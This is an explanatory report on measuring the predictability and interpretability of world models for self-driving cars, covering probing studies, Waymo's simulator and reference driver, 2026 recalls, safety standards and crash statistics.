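Here $i$ is the task, such as a journey, $s$ is the system and $u$ is the user. $V$ is the validity of the result, for example whether the car arrives safely, and $v$ is its observed value. The predictor $\hat{p}$ comes from a family $\mathcal{F}_b$, where $b$ limits the data, computing power or inputs it can use. The penalty $S$ is a proper scoring rule, such as the log score or the Brier score, which means that the true probability gets the lowest average penalty.

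The six imaginary driving systems described earlier, which share an average of 62.5%, show what the definition adds:

- System A does worse as roads become more winding, and system B as fog thickens. A simple curve with one input predicts each of them well.
- Systems C and D depend on bends and fog together, so the predictor needs both inputs.
- Systems E and F fail in patterns that no simple curve captures, if there is a pattern at all.

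If each journey counts as either a success or a failure, a predictor that always answers 62.5% has a Brier score, or penalty, of 0.234 for any of the six systems. If system A failed on exactly the most winding 37.5% of journeys, a predictor that used data about the road could bring the penalty close to zero, and an operator could keep the car off those roads. An operator of system F has no such rule until somebody finds a pattern in its failures. The paper calls the conditions in which a system predictably works its validity envelope, and defines it as the largest set of cases in which expected validity is above one limit and the predictor's penalty is below another.

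Under this definition, unpredictability depends on the family of predictors, so system C is hard to predict from bends alone but easier to predict when fog is also an input. The definition also makes a car that fails on every journey perfectly predictable, so the paper weighs predictability against validity, although it would prioritise predictability over performance.

An outside predictor can run before the car sets off, while measures of the model's own confidence, such as sample spread and C³, require the model to run first. It can also use facts that the model never receives, such as the weather report, the school timetable or the failures of other systems on the same route. The same predictor can cover several systems, including one not yet built. But it needs a record of successes and failures to learn from, and conditions missing from that record can mislead it just as they mislead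 the model.

The direct pipelines of Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin come close to testing this idea. Each is a separate network that learned from past outcomes to predict whether a run would stay safe. But they predict whether a controller will succeed, and a world model's forecasts can be wrong while the controller does well. One example in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is a video generator whose developers want to predict the quality of an upgraded version from its size and training data, but the paper describes research on such trends as being at a very early stage. This evidence therefore leaves open how well an outside predictor would work for a world model's forecasts. To find out, an engineer could log the fog, bends, parked vehicles and horizon for each rollout, along with whether the forecast's error stayed within a set limit. The engineer could then train a small predictor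 on those logs and compare its predictions with the model's own confidence on streets new to both.

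## How is the interpretability of a world model measured?

A record of past failures can show that a model does badly in fog, but not why. To find the cause, an engineer needs to know what the latents stand for and whether the predictor changes them as physics requires. Peper and colleagues define a physically interpretable world model by two conditions. First, some function $v$ must convert each latent into the physical state of the scene, such as a car's position and speed. Second, advancing a latent with the predictor and then applying $v$ must give the same state as applying $v$ first and then the laws of motion.

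Their definition leaves out the action. With the action added, and with $s_t$ for the true state and $F$ for the real physics, the conditions are

$$v(z_t) = s_t, \qquad v\big(P(z_t,a_t)\big) = F\big(v(z_t),a_t\big)$$

No trained network will satisfy these equations exactly, so an engineer would measure how far it misses each one:

$$e_{\text{read}} = v(z_t) - s_t, \qquad e_{\text{step}} = v\big(P(z_t,a_t)\big) - F\big(v(z_t),a_t\big)$$

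Suppose a car is 10 metres along a street, moving at 8 m/s, and brakes at 4 m/s² for half a second. It ends up at 13.5 metres with a speed of 6 m/s. The table shows two faulty models of this event.

| Fault | Read from the present latent | Physics applied to that reading | Read after the model's own step | Reading error | Stepping error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor ignores the brake | 10.2 m, 8 m/s | 13.7 m, 6 m/s | 14.2 m, 8 m/s | 0.2 m, 0 m/s | 0.5 m, 2 m/s |
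| Encoder gets the speed wrong | 10 m, 6 m/s | 12.5 m, 4 m/s | 12.5 m, 4 m/s | 0 m, −2 m/s | 0 m, 0 m/s |

Both forecasts are wrong, but the models need different fixes. The model that doesn't account for the brake has nearly correct latents and needs a better predictor. The other model needs a better encoder, because its predictor follows the laws of motion perfectly but starts from the wrong speed.

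The definition is too strict for a street scene if taken literally. It requires every variable needed to describe the scene's true dynamics. In the parked van example, these include the position of a hidden pedestrian, which no function of the latent can recover. The definition also assumes that $F$ is known, but nobody has an equation for when a person steps off a kerb. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) uses a narrower version that covers only the variables in a known set of equations, such as position, velocity and angle.

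### Four principles and two benchmarks

Peper and colleagues propose four principles for building such models. They tested the principles on a simulated cart pole, whose state has four variables, and a simulated lunar lander, whose state has eight. Every model had a latent vector of 64 numbers, and the baseline model learned to match the first few of these to physical variables. They scored the first three principles by the squared error of the predicted physical state at several horizons.

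One principle is to divide the latent by function. A driving model might have one part for the car's motion, another for how other road users move relative to it, and a third for everything else. *Phys-JEPA* (2026), a model for forecasting physical measurements, splits its latent into a physical part and a residual part. In the experiments, separating the physical variables from the visual features significantly reduced the error at long horizons.

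Another principle concerns how the latents respond when an image changes. Making a street scene brighter should leave the car's position in the latent unchanged, while shifting the car in the image should shift its position in the latent by the matching amount. Training can penalize departures from this rule:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert E(g(x)) - h(E(x))\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $g$ is a change to the image and $h$ is the change that should follow in the latent. If $g$ changes the brightness, $h$ leaves the physical part of the latent unchanged. This penalty lowered the error on the lander but had less effect on the cart pole.

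Developers should also use whatever physical labels they have, even incomplete ones. If a recording has only position labels, they can estimate velocities from the positions and train on both. Adding the estimated velocities improved forecasts at every horizon on both benchmarks.

The remaining principle is to generate each part of the picture with its own small decoder, because proving anything about one large decoder is too hard. This had a measurable cost:

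| Decoder | Parameters | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole, single | 200,259 | 0.029 | 0.997 |
| Cart pole, three parts | 144,665 | 0.052 | 0.996 |
| Lander, single | 360,773 | 0.188 | 0.869 |
| Lander, three parts | 78,101 | 0.306 | 0.629 |

The squared error rose by 81% on the cart pole and 63% on the lander. Peper and colleagues call the quality comparable, which is fair for the cart pole's SSIM but not for these errors. The experiment does not isolate the effect of dividing the picture on quality, because the small decoders also had fewer parameters in total and received exact physical states instead of learned latents.

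### What a probe can show

In a large model, nobody knows $v$ in advance, so researchers estimate it with probes. They freeze the model, train a probe to compute a quantity such as speed from the latents, and test it on new recordings. The usual score compares the probe's answers $\hat{y}$ with the true values $y$ and their average $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

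An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. If speeds in the test recordings have a standard deviation of 5 m/s, an $R^2$ of 0.95 means a typical error of 1.1 m/s. If the standard deviation were only 1 m/s, the same error would give a negative $R^2$. Judging whether a high score is good enough therefore requires converting it to an error in metres or metres per second.

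Mammen and colleagues used two kinds of probe on their highway-manoeuvre generator, which has a latent of ten numbers. One is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers. The other is a small neural network, which can also find more complicated relationships.

| Quantity | $R^2$, linear probe | $R^2$, network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Initial sideways position | 0.952 | 0.989 |
| Final speed | 0.951 | 0.977 |
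| Change in speed | 0.756 | 0.888 |
| Acceleration before the manoeuvre | 0.195 | 0.631 |
| Duration of the manoeuvre | 0.071 | 0.456 |

The latents hold information about timing, but a weighted sum of them can't recover it. The weak result may be partly due to the reference accelerations, which Mammen and colleagues computed by fitting three straight lines to each speed curve. Those lines explained only about 21% of the variation in speed.

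A high $R^2$ does not prove that the model learned anything from training. Mammen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random vectors, which scored about zero, and with principal component analysis, a standard statistical compression method that uses no neural network. The best single latent scored higher than the best single component for initial sideways position (0.762 against 0.676) but lower for change in speed (0.501 against 0.767). *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on real robot recordings, a probe recovered the force on the robot's wrist from an untrained network with an $R^2$ of 0.91. The score was high because force was one of the network's inputs. After the network was trained to predict only future latents, the score fell to −0.16. When it was trained to predict force and the robot's pose as well, the score was 0.88.

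A low $R^2$ also doesn't prove that the information is gone. In the highway generator's decoder, the linear probe's $R^2$ for initial sideways position fell from 0.970 to 0.102 at one middle layer, then rose to 0.985 at the next. The middle layer must have kept the information in a form that the linear probe couldn't use.

Scores can also change during a rollout. Mammen and colleagues probed a small recurrent model at three points in a sequence of 100 steps:

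| Quantity | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial sideways position | 0.982 | 0.571 | 0.131 |
| Initial speed | 0.984 | 0.837 | 0.554 |
| Final sideways position | 0.475 | 0.779 | 1.000 |

By the end of the rollout, the vehicle's starting position could barely be recovered with the probe. This was a minimal demonstration model without action inputs, so the result is little evidence about driving models in use. Losing the starting position is also harmless if the current position and speed are enough to continue the forecast. But if the camera recorded someone walking behind the van at step 10, it would be dangerous for the model to lose that information by the time the car arrived. Probing only at the start of a rollout would not reveal the loss.

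### Inside V-JEPA 2

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. One task used pairs of videos that match until an object vanishes, changes shape or reverses its path in one of them. In V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy at picking out the impossible video jumped from about 50% (chance) to 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output, so probing only the final layer would understate what the encoder had computed.

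In simulated videos of a moving ball, probes could recover speed from the earliest layers but direction only from about a third of the way through the network. Joseph and colleagues then stopped the attention heads at that depth from using nearby patches. Attention heads are the units that combine information from different parts of a video. The $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on the impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at recognizing objects in still images barely changed (33.7% to 33.1%). The local processing was therefore necessary for the motion results.

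Changing the direction stored in the latents was much harder than reading it. When Joseph and colleagues altered the latents along a single axis found by a probe, the decoded direction stayed more than 80° from the target. Altering the latents along all the axes the team had found reduced the error to below 0.5°. Direction occupied about 40 to 50 independent dimensions at this depth, and these barely overlapped with the dimensions that separated possible from impossible videos. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the models don't compute a few physical variables once and reuse them, as a physics engine would.

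So a function $v$ exists for direction, but it draws on dozens of dimensions. A warning system could still use this function, although an engineer would find it hard to inspect or edit. The experiment also did not test the second half of Peper and colleagues' definition. It measured what a probe decoded from the encoder after the change, not what V-JEPA 2's predictor would forecast.

*Probing the Latent World* (2026) argues that when researchers attach a trained decoder or a language model to the latents, they cannot tell how much of the output comes from the attachment. The paper instead compresses V-JEPA 2's latents into discrete symbols. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a code with few active features, did not help in Mammen and colleagues' small transformer. The $R^2$ for initial sideways position fell from 0.956 to 0.934, and the accelerations and durations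 remained hard to recover.

### Readable variables that the model does not use

A probe can score very well on a world model that makes dangerous forecasts. For example, a probe might show that the latents of a car's world model encode whether the road is wet, even though the predictor forecasts the same stopping distance on wet and dry roads. To detect this, a tester has to vary the wetness and check whether the forecast changes by the right amount.

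Tan and colleagues did so in a simulation where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, in drag and in how stiff they are to the touch. Their measure is the slope ratio:

$$S = \frac{\text{change in the forecast per unit of the parameter}}{\text{change in the true outcome per unit of the parameter}}$$

The score is 1 when the forecast depends on the parameter in the same way the physics does, and 0 when the forecast ignores it. The models compared were a standard model, a model with extra training targets that made the parameters easier to recover, and a model that received the true parameters as inputs. The "push" rows show the error in predicting the difference between pushing an object and applying no force. An error of 1 in these rows is as bad as predicting no difference.

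| Measurement | Standard | Extra targets | True parameters given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, probe $R^2$ | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass, slope ratio for a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Error in the effect of a push | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Drag, probe $R^2$ | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag, slope ratio after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The extra targets made mass much easier to read from the model but did not make the predicted effect of a push more accurate. On clips of objects gliding freely, a probe recovered drag almost perfectly from the model with the extra targets, yet that model predicted longer glides for objects with more drag, when they should have been shorter. In a model without the extra targets, probes recovered drag only partly, but the predicted glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate, with a slope ratio of 1.04.

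Even the model that received the true parameters responded to mass only about half as strongly as it should. Tan and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training objective. They froze the model that had been trained with extra targets and trained a new output network on the difference between the outcomes of two actions. This network's error in predicting the effect of a push was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for one trained to predict future latents. The models had about five million parameters and operated in a two-dimensional world, and larger ones may behave differently.

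A more direct test is to change a latent and see how the output changes. When Mammen and colleagues raised the latent most closely tied to speed by 0.2, the generated vehicle's speed changed by 0.16 standard deviations. Six of the ten latents had little or no effect on any physical quantity. Even a fourth-degree curve explained only 34% to 77% of the variation in the responses, so a tester can't assume that doubling the change will double the effect.

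This experiment shows that the decoder uses the latents. Testing the predictor requires changing a latent at one moment and tracking the effect at later moments. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) did this for a simulated arm with two joints, shifting one latent at a time while holding the others fixed. The model had learned that the inner joint affects the outer one, and the changes in the pictures were consistent with that. However, a shifted latent may be one that no real frame would produce, so the model's response to it may be poor evidence of how the model normally operates.

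### Do interpretable models forecast better?

Several results suggest that they do. Three of Peper and colleagues' four principles reduced forecast error. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin report that their models made more accurate long forecasts than purely data-driven models on the cart pole, the lander and the small Donkey Car racers. Their models train on rough estimates of the physical state, such as the ranges that GPS or radar can supply. The predictor uses equations of motion of known form and learns their parameters, such as mass or friction. The best versions first learned to compress the image into discrete latents and then extracted the physical variables with a second encoder.

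But these models also received physical labels or equations that the comparison models did not. The equations alone could explain the better forecasts in unfamiliar conditions. For example, the fluid model described earlier had built-in physical structure that kept its error small when gravity rose by half.

*JEPA-x* (2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations because it compares different ways of using physical data. Training the latents to reproduce the physical state directly made positions easier to recover, but did not bring comparable gains in forecasting or control. Training a video encoder and a physical-state encoder to predict each other's future latents improved both forecasting and control, and the benefit remained when a newly trained predictor replaced the original. Pairing each video with the wrong physical trajectory made results worse than using video alone. The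 gains came from learning how the physical state changes over time, which latents can fail to capture even when positions are easy to recover from them.

A model with readable latents can still forecast very poorly. The language-model forecaster described earlier used plain object positions as its latent, yet it missed most of the unsafe cart-pole runs when predicting thirty steps ahead.

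## What do operators, standards and regulators ask of these models?

Regulators approve or restrict whole vehicles and seldom examine a world model by itself. A world model concerns them either as part of the vehicle or as a tool for testing the vehicle. Waymo has publicly described using one for testing.

### A simulator for events the cars have never met

Waymo announced its World Model on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). According to Waymo, most developers train their simulators only on recordings from their own cars, so the simulators learn only from situations those cars have encountered. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and trained it further to generate measurements for Waymo's own lidar. The demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded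 cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can use driving inputs to send the car along a different route from the recorded one, or to check whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can use layout controls to change the road, the traffic signals and how other road users behave. They can use text to change the weather or time of day, or to request an entire scene. To test the van scene, an engineer could place a pedestrian behind the van, change noon to dusk and repeat the approach at a higher speed.

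The announcement offers demonstrations but no benchmark scores or independent evaluation. The rare scenes are also the hardest to check. If no car in the fleet has ever recorded an elephant, engineers have no lidar recording to compare with the generated one. The "what if" runs are hard to check too, because nobody knows how the other drivers would have reacted if the car had not yielded. Two of the three traffic models Schofield and colleagues tested often failed at such reactions.

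The British developer Wayve has published more about its simulator. Its 2025 technical report describes GAIA-2, a model that generates video for several cameras at once but no lidar data. Engineers control the video by specifying the car's motion, the positions of other road users, the weather and the road layout. Wayve reports Fréchet distances and also measures whether road users appear where the engineer placed them. These scores measure realism and control, but they don't show whether driving software that passes a simulated test would also pass it on the road.

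### When simulated runs count as evidence

Suppose an engineer runs the van scene 2,000 times with a pedestrian stepping out every time, and the car hits the pedestrian in four runs. To turn this into a risk per approach, the engineer needs to know how often people really step out:

$$P(\text{hit}) = P(\text{steps out}) \times P(\text{hit}\mid\text{steps out}) = 0.1 \times 0.002 = 0.0002$$

That is one collision in 5,000 approaches. The simulator supplies only the 0.002. The 0.1 has to be measured on real streets, and if it is 0.3 when school lets out, the risk triples.

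The simulated collision rate of 0.002 is right only if the driving software reacts to generated images as it would to real ones. If generated pedestrians become recognizable 0.3 seconds too early, a car travelling at 17 mph gains 2.3 metres in which to brake, and the simulated rate comes out too low. Running the scene a million times would reduce the statistical error but not this bias.

An engineer can look for such errors by recreating real encounters in the simulator and comparing when the software brakes in each version. Checking the collision rate takes far more data. After $n$ real encounters without a collision, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$, so 300 encounters would still allow a rate of 1%, five times the simulated one. Lowering the limit to the simulated rate of 0.2% would take about 1,500. Engineers can measure the braking time and the smallest gap to the pedestrian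 in every encounter, so comparing these reveals a disagreement much sooner.

The EU already requires manufacturers seeking approval for fully automated vehicles to show that any simulations they rely on are credible. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, they must assess what their simulation tools can do, how accurately the tools reproduce reference data, whether the data and algorithms are sound, how much training users need, and whether the tools suit the purpose. Robot developers have published correlations between simulated and real success rates, but Waymo's announcement contains no comparable figure for driving.

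### A reference driver that reacts to surprise

UN rules adopted in June 2026 require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). An engineer applying that test to a particular near-miss needs a model of such a driver, because even a perfect simulator would not establish how well the car should have done.

An earlier rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, includes a simple driver model in which the driver recognizes a risk and starts braking after a fixed delay of 0.75 seconds. Waymo (2022) argued that no fixed response time suits every scenario, because drivers react quickly to a sudden event and more slowly to one that develops gradually. Its benchmark at the time measured response time from the moment the driver would first be surprised.

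The newer Reference Driver (ReD) also chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Waymo uses it to assess how well its own software avoids crashes (Waymo, 2026). The research model behind ReD appears in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature Communications* paper by researchers at Delft University of Technology and Waymo. The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low over time.

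The simulated driver doesn't receive the other car's exact position and speed. It sees how large the car looks and how fast that size grows. For a car of width $W$ at distance $d$, closing at speed $v$, these are approximately

$$\varphi \approx \frac{W}{d}, \qquad \dot{\varphi} \approx \frac{Wv}{d^2}$$

As a driver closes on a 1.8-metre-wide car at 5 m/s, the angle the car takes up in the driver's view grows by 0.0036 radians per second at 50 metres but only 0.0009 at 100 metres. Drivers don't notice growth below a certain threshold, which is one reason they react late when a distant car brakes.

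In Schumann and colleagues' model, the driver then considers many possible paths for the other car, generated with simple equations of motion plus random noise. The model favours paths that obey traffic norms, such as staying in lane. Without this preference, the driver would constantly expect oncoming cars to swerve and would take needless evasive action. Once a car has broken a norm, the model stops favouring paths in which that car obeys it.

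Surprise measures how badly the driver's present plan suits these imagined futures. The driver prefers to keep a certain speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safety margin and avoid collisions. If $V$ is the value of the plan by these preferences, on a scale where the best outcome scores 0 and worse ones score below it, a simplified version of the calculation is

$$s_t = -k\,V_t, \qquad A_{t+1} = A_t + s_t$$

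The constant $k$ sets the scale, and $A$ is the surprise accumulated so far. While $A$ is below a threshold, the driver extends the current plan by one step. When $A$ reaches the threshold, the driver drops the plan and searches for a new one. With a threshold of 12, the driver searches for a new plan after two steps if surprise is 6 per step, and after twelve steps if it is 1 per step. The driver therefore responds quickly to sudden dangers without a separate rule for them.

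The log score, by contrast, penalizes a forecaster for any improbable event. A truck swerving on the far side of a divided road is improbable, but it barely affects the driver's plan, so it causes little surprise in this model.

Human limits also apply to the new plan. The driver can consider only a limited number of options and needs 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three situations:

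- **A car ahead brakes suddenly.** The human data were a combined analysis of earlier studies of braking times, plus braking strengths from recordings of real driving in the United States and Africa.
- **An oncoming car cuts across the driver's lane.** The data came from a driving-simulator study in the UK.
- **A car turns into the driver's path at an intersection without giving way.** The data came from a simulator study in Canada.

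The paper reports that the model closely reproduced when people responded, which manoeuvre they chose and how they carried it out. The researchers set the parameters by hand to fit the first two situations and kept them unchanged for the third, the intersection, which makes it the strongest test. Even there, the researchers had to specify which traffic norm applied, and the other car never reacted to the driver.

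All three situations involve another vehicle, so they give no direct evidence about a pedestrian behind a van. Waymo's benchmark needs to represent how a careful, competent person should drive, but a model fitted to people in experiments describes how those people drive. Waymo's announcement doesn't report how its own software compares with ReD. The research code is available for non-commercial use, so other researchers can test the human model.

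### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show some situations its cars handled badly in service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April, an empty robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets.

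The April car detected the water but responded to it wrongly. The filing leaves the cause field blank and doesn't mention a world model, so it isn't evidence for or against one. The incident does show why a convincing simulation of a flood isn't enough. Waymo had presented a simulated flooded cul-de-sac two months earlier, but driving conditions there differ from those on a 40 mph road, and the announcement doesn't report how the driving software behaved in the simulation.

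The failures at construction zones were more varied. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, in which cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo says this happened because the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Correcting only the recognition could leave the second problem in place.

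Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating their software on 16 June. The update improves recognition, gives construction zones more priority and slows cars that may be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The filing contains no test results for the update and no count of the closures that cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

On 5 November three Waymo robotaxis drove into an active construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. The dates come from The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News reports that the department stressed that the new incidents happened after the corrective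 actions that followed earlier incidents in May.

Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the United States and filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a robotaxi had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. This resembles the hidden-pedestrian problem, except that the car had already detected the person.

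An earlier fix for cars that passed stopped school buses is in similar doubt. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA is investigating whether it worked, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and says its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. Both claims can be true even if the software fails repeatedly in one rare kind of situation.

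### Rules for the vehicle and rules for its parts

The main texts differ in legal force and in what they cover.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Binding? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since January 2021 | In countries that apply it | Automated lane keeping |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted June 2026 | In countries that apply it, once in force | Whole automated driving system |
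| UN Global Technical Regulation | Part of the June 2026 package | Only through national law | Whole automated driving system |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Yes, but mostly indirectly for cars | AI systems, including safety components |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | No | Functions of road vehicles |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | No | AI components of road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | No | Whole autonomous vehicle |

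The UN's vehicle forum adopted its new rules on 24 June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and two light-vehicle categories, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the Regulation only on 30 July. The underlying treaty gives them six months from notification to object, until the end of January 2027.

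The United States is not a party to that treaty. It belongs to a separate agreement for global technical regulations, which take effect only when a country writes them into its own law. Waymo's American robotaxis are therefore regulated mainly by NHTSA, through its recall powers, and by states such as California, through permits, and both respond to how the vehicle behaves.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, write a safety case, monitor its vehicles after launch, and test them virtually, on a track and on real roads. It sets no single score to pass, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the draft by the law firm Sidley. A world model used for virtual testing falls under these rules as a test tool. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the accompanying draft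 guidance covers the credibility of simulations but adds no obligations. Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data for oversight, so investigators can reconstruct what a car did even if nobody can explain its neural network.

Foreseeability has a legal meaning in Regulation No. 157, which requires that the lane-keeping system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A pedestrian at the parked van is foreseeable in this sense every time the car approaches, even when nobody appears. Whether the car can prevent a collision depends largely on its speed when it reaches the van.

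ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a sensor or algorithm works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not, then try to shrink both hazardous groups. The flooded 40 mph road was certainly a known hazardous scenario after 20 April, and Waymo's first response was to keep its cars away from such roads.

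UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It doesn't prescribe a technology or set a pass mark, so a developer may use a world model that nobody can interpret if the rest of the argument is strong enough. Under the standard, developers should also track indicators in service that would show when an assumption in the safety case has failed. Such an indicator should pick up incidents like the November ones on California's freeways.

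ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to setting requirements for a world model itself. A developer works out what each AI component must achieve for the vehicle to be safe. An onboard world model might have to forecast the stopping distance on a wet road to within two metres. The developer must then use the training data, design and tests to argue that the remaining errors don't create an unreasonable risk. Under the specification, robustness and explainability can support this argument. A world model that only generates tests never runs in the car, so its errors affect safety through the test evidence it produces.

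The EU AI Act has the most explicit language on transparency. Providers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks, state how accurate the system is, allow human oversight and make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. But Article 2 exempts vehicles under EU type approval from most of these duties. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers decisions that significantly affect a person in listed areas such as employment and credit, so a pedestrian couldn't use it to learn why a car failed to brake.

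## Does safe operation depend on predictability?

The argument that safe operation depends on predictability has two premises: a machine should operate only where its risk of causing harm is low, and nobody can know where the risk is low without anticipating where the machine will fail. If both are true, operating a machine safely requires its failures to be predictable.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should take priority over performance in AI systems generally. Developers can't verify every journey a self-driving car might make, and passengers about to drive through foggy mountains can't learn much about the risk of that trip from an average success rate. An operator therefore needs to estimate the chance of harm for each trip and refuse the trip if the estimate is above a set limit. The paper also argues that when a delivery robot fails, whether anyone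 could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether anyone can explain it afterwards.

Suppose car A fails on 1% of journeys, at random, and car B fails on 3%, always in fog. An operator can avoid all of car B's failures by keeping it parked in fog, but cannot avoid car A's. Car B is therefore the better choice, even though it fails three times as often when both cars are driven in all weather.

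However, the result depends on how well the operator can predict fog. If 5% of journeys are foggy, car B fails on 60% of those, and the weather forecast misses one foggy journey in ten, then car B still fails on about 0.3% of all journeys. A third car that fails at random on 0.1% of journeys would do better without any restrictions, so predictability can't always take priority over performance.

### Low compared with what?

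The first premise doesn't specify how low the risk must be. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that compared releasing automated cars once they crash slightly less often than people with waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, early release prevented more harm. If cars only need to be safer than people, a car that often fails in fog should still drive in fog if people do even worse there. Waymo has a commercial interest in early release, though it also says it releases a car only after its safety case shows an absence of unreasonable risk.

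Comparing a self-driving car with human drivers changes the acceptable level of risk, but the operator still has to find out where the car exceeds that level. If the car is safer than people on most streets but more dangerous near schools, keeping it away from schools prevents more harm than releasing it everywhere or not at all.

### Evidence from miles driven

The second premise faces a stronger objection, because a good accident record can show that risk is low without anyone predicting a single failure. The amount of driving this takes depends on how rare the accident is. If crashes of some kind occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the same 95% limit as for the collision-free encounters discussed earlier:

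$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatal crash rate of human drivers in the United States at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. To show that their rate is lower, self-driving cars would have to drive about 210 to 270 million miles with no fatal crashes, or 340 to 430 million with one. Even cars with half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of driving the 210 to 270 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and Waymo says this is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths.

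Less severe crashes are common enough to give clearer results. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas, 82% fewer with any injury and 93% fewer with an injured pedestrian. Waymo has a financial interest in the results and chose the methods, but it publishes its mileage and crash lists so others can repeat the calculation.

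*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an outside check by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. They read the crash reports that operators must send to the US road-safety regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The study is a preprint and depends on Waymo for both the mileage and the crash descriptions. Waymo also quotes the IIHS research chief on its website under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

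Those descriptions can be incomplete. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, used a language model to classify reports from all operators. Of the crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model labelled 17.9% as too minor to report to the police, because the written account never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by checking a separate airbag field.

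Jang also found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that caused injury. They probably don't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys.

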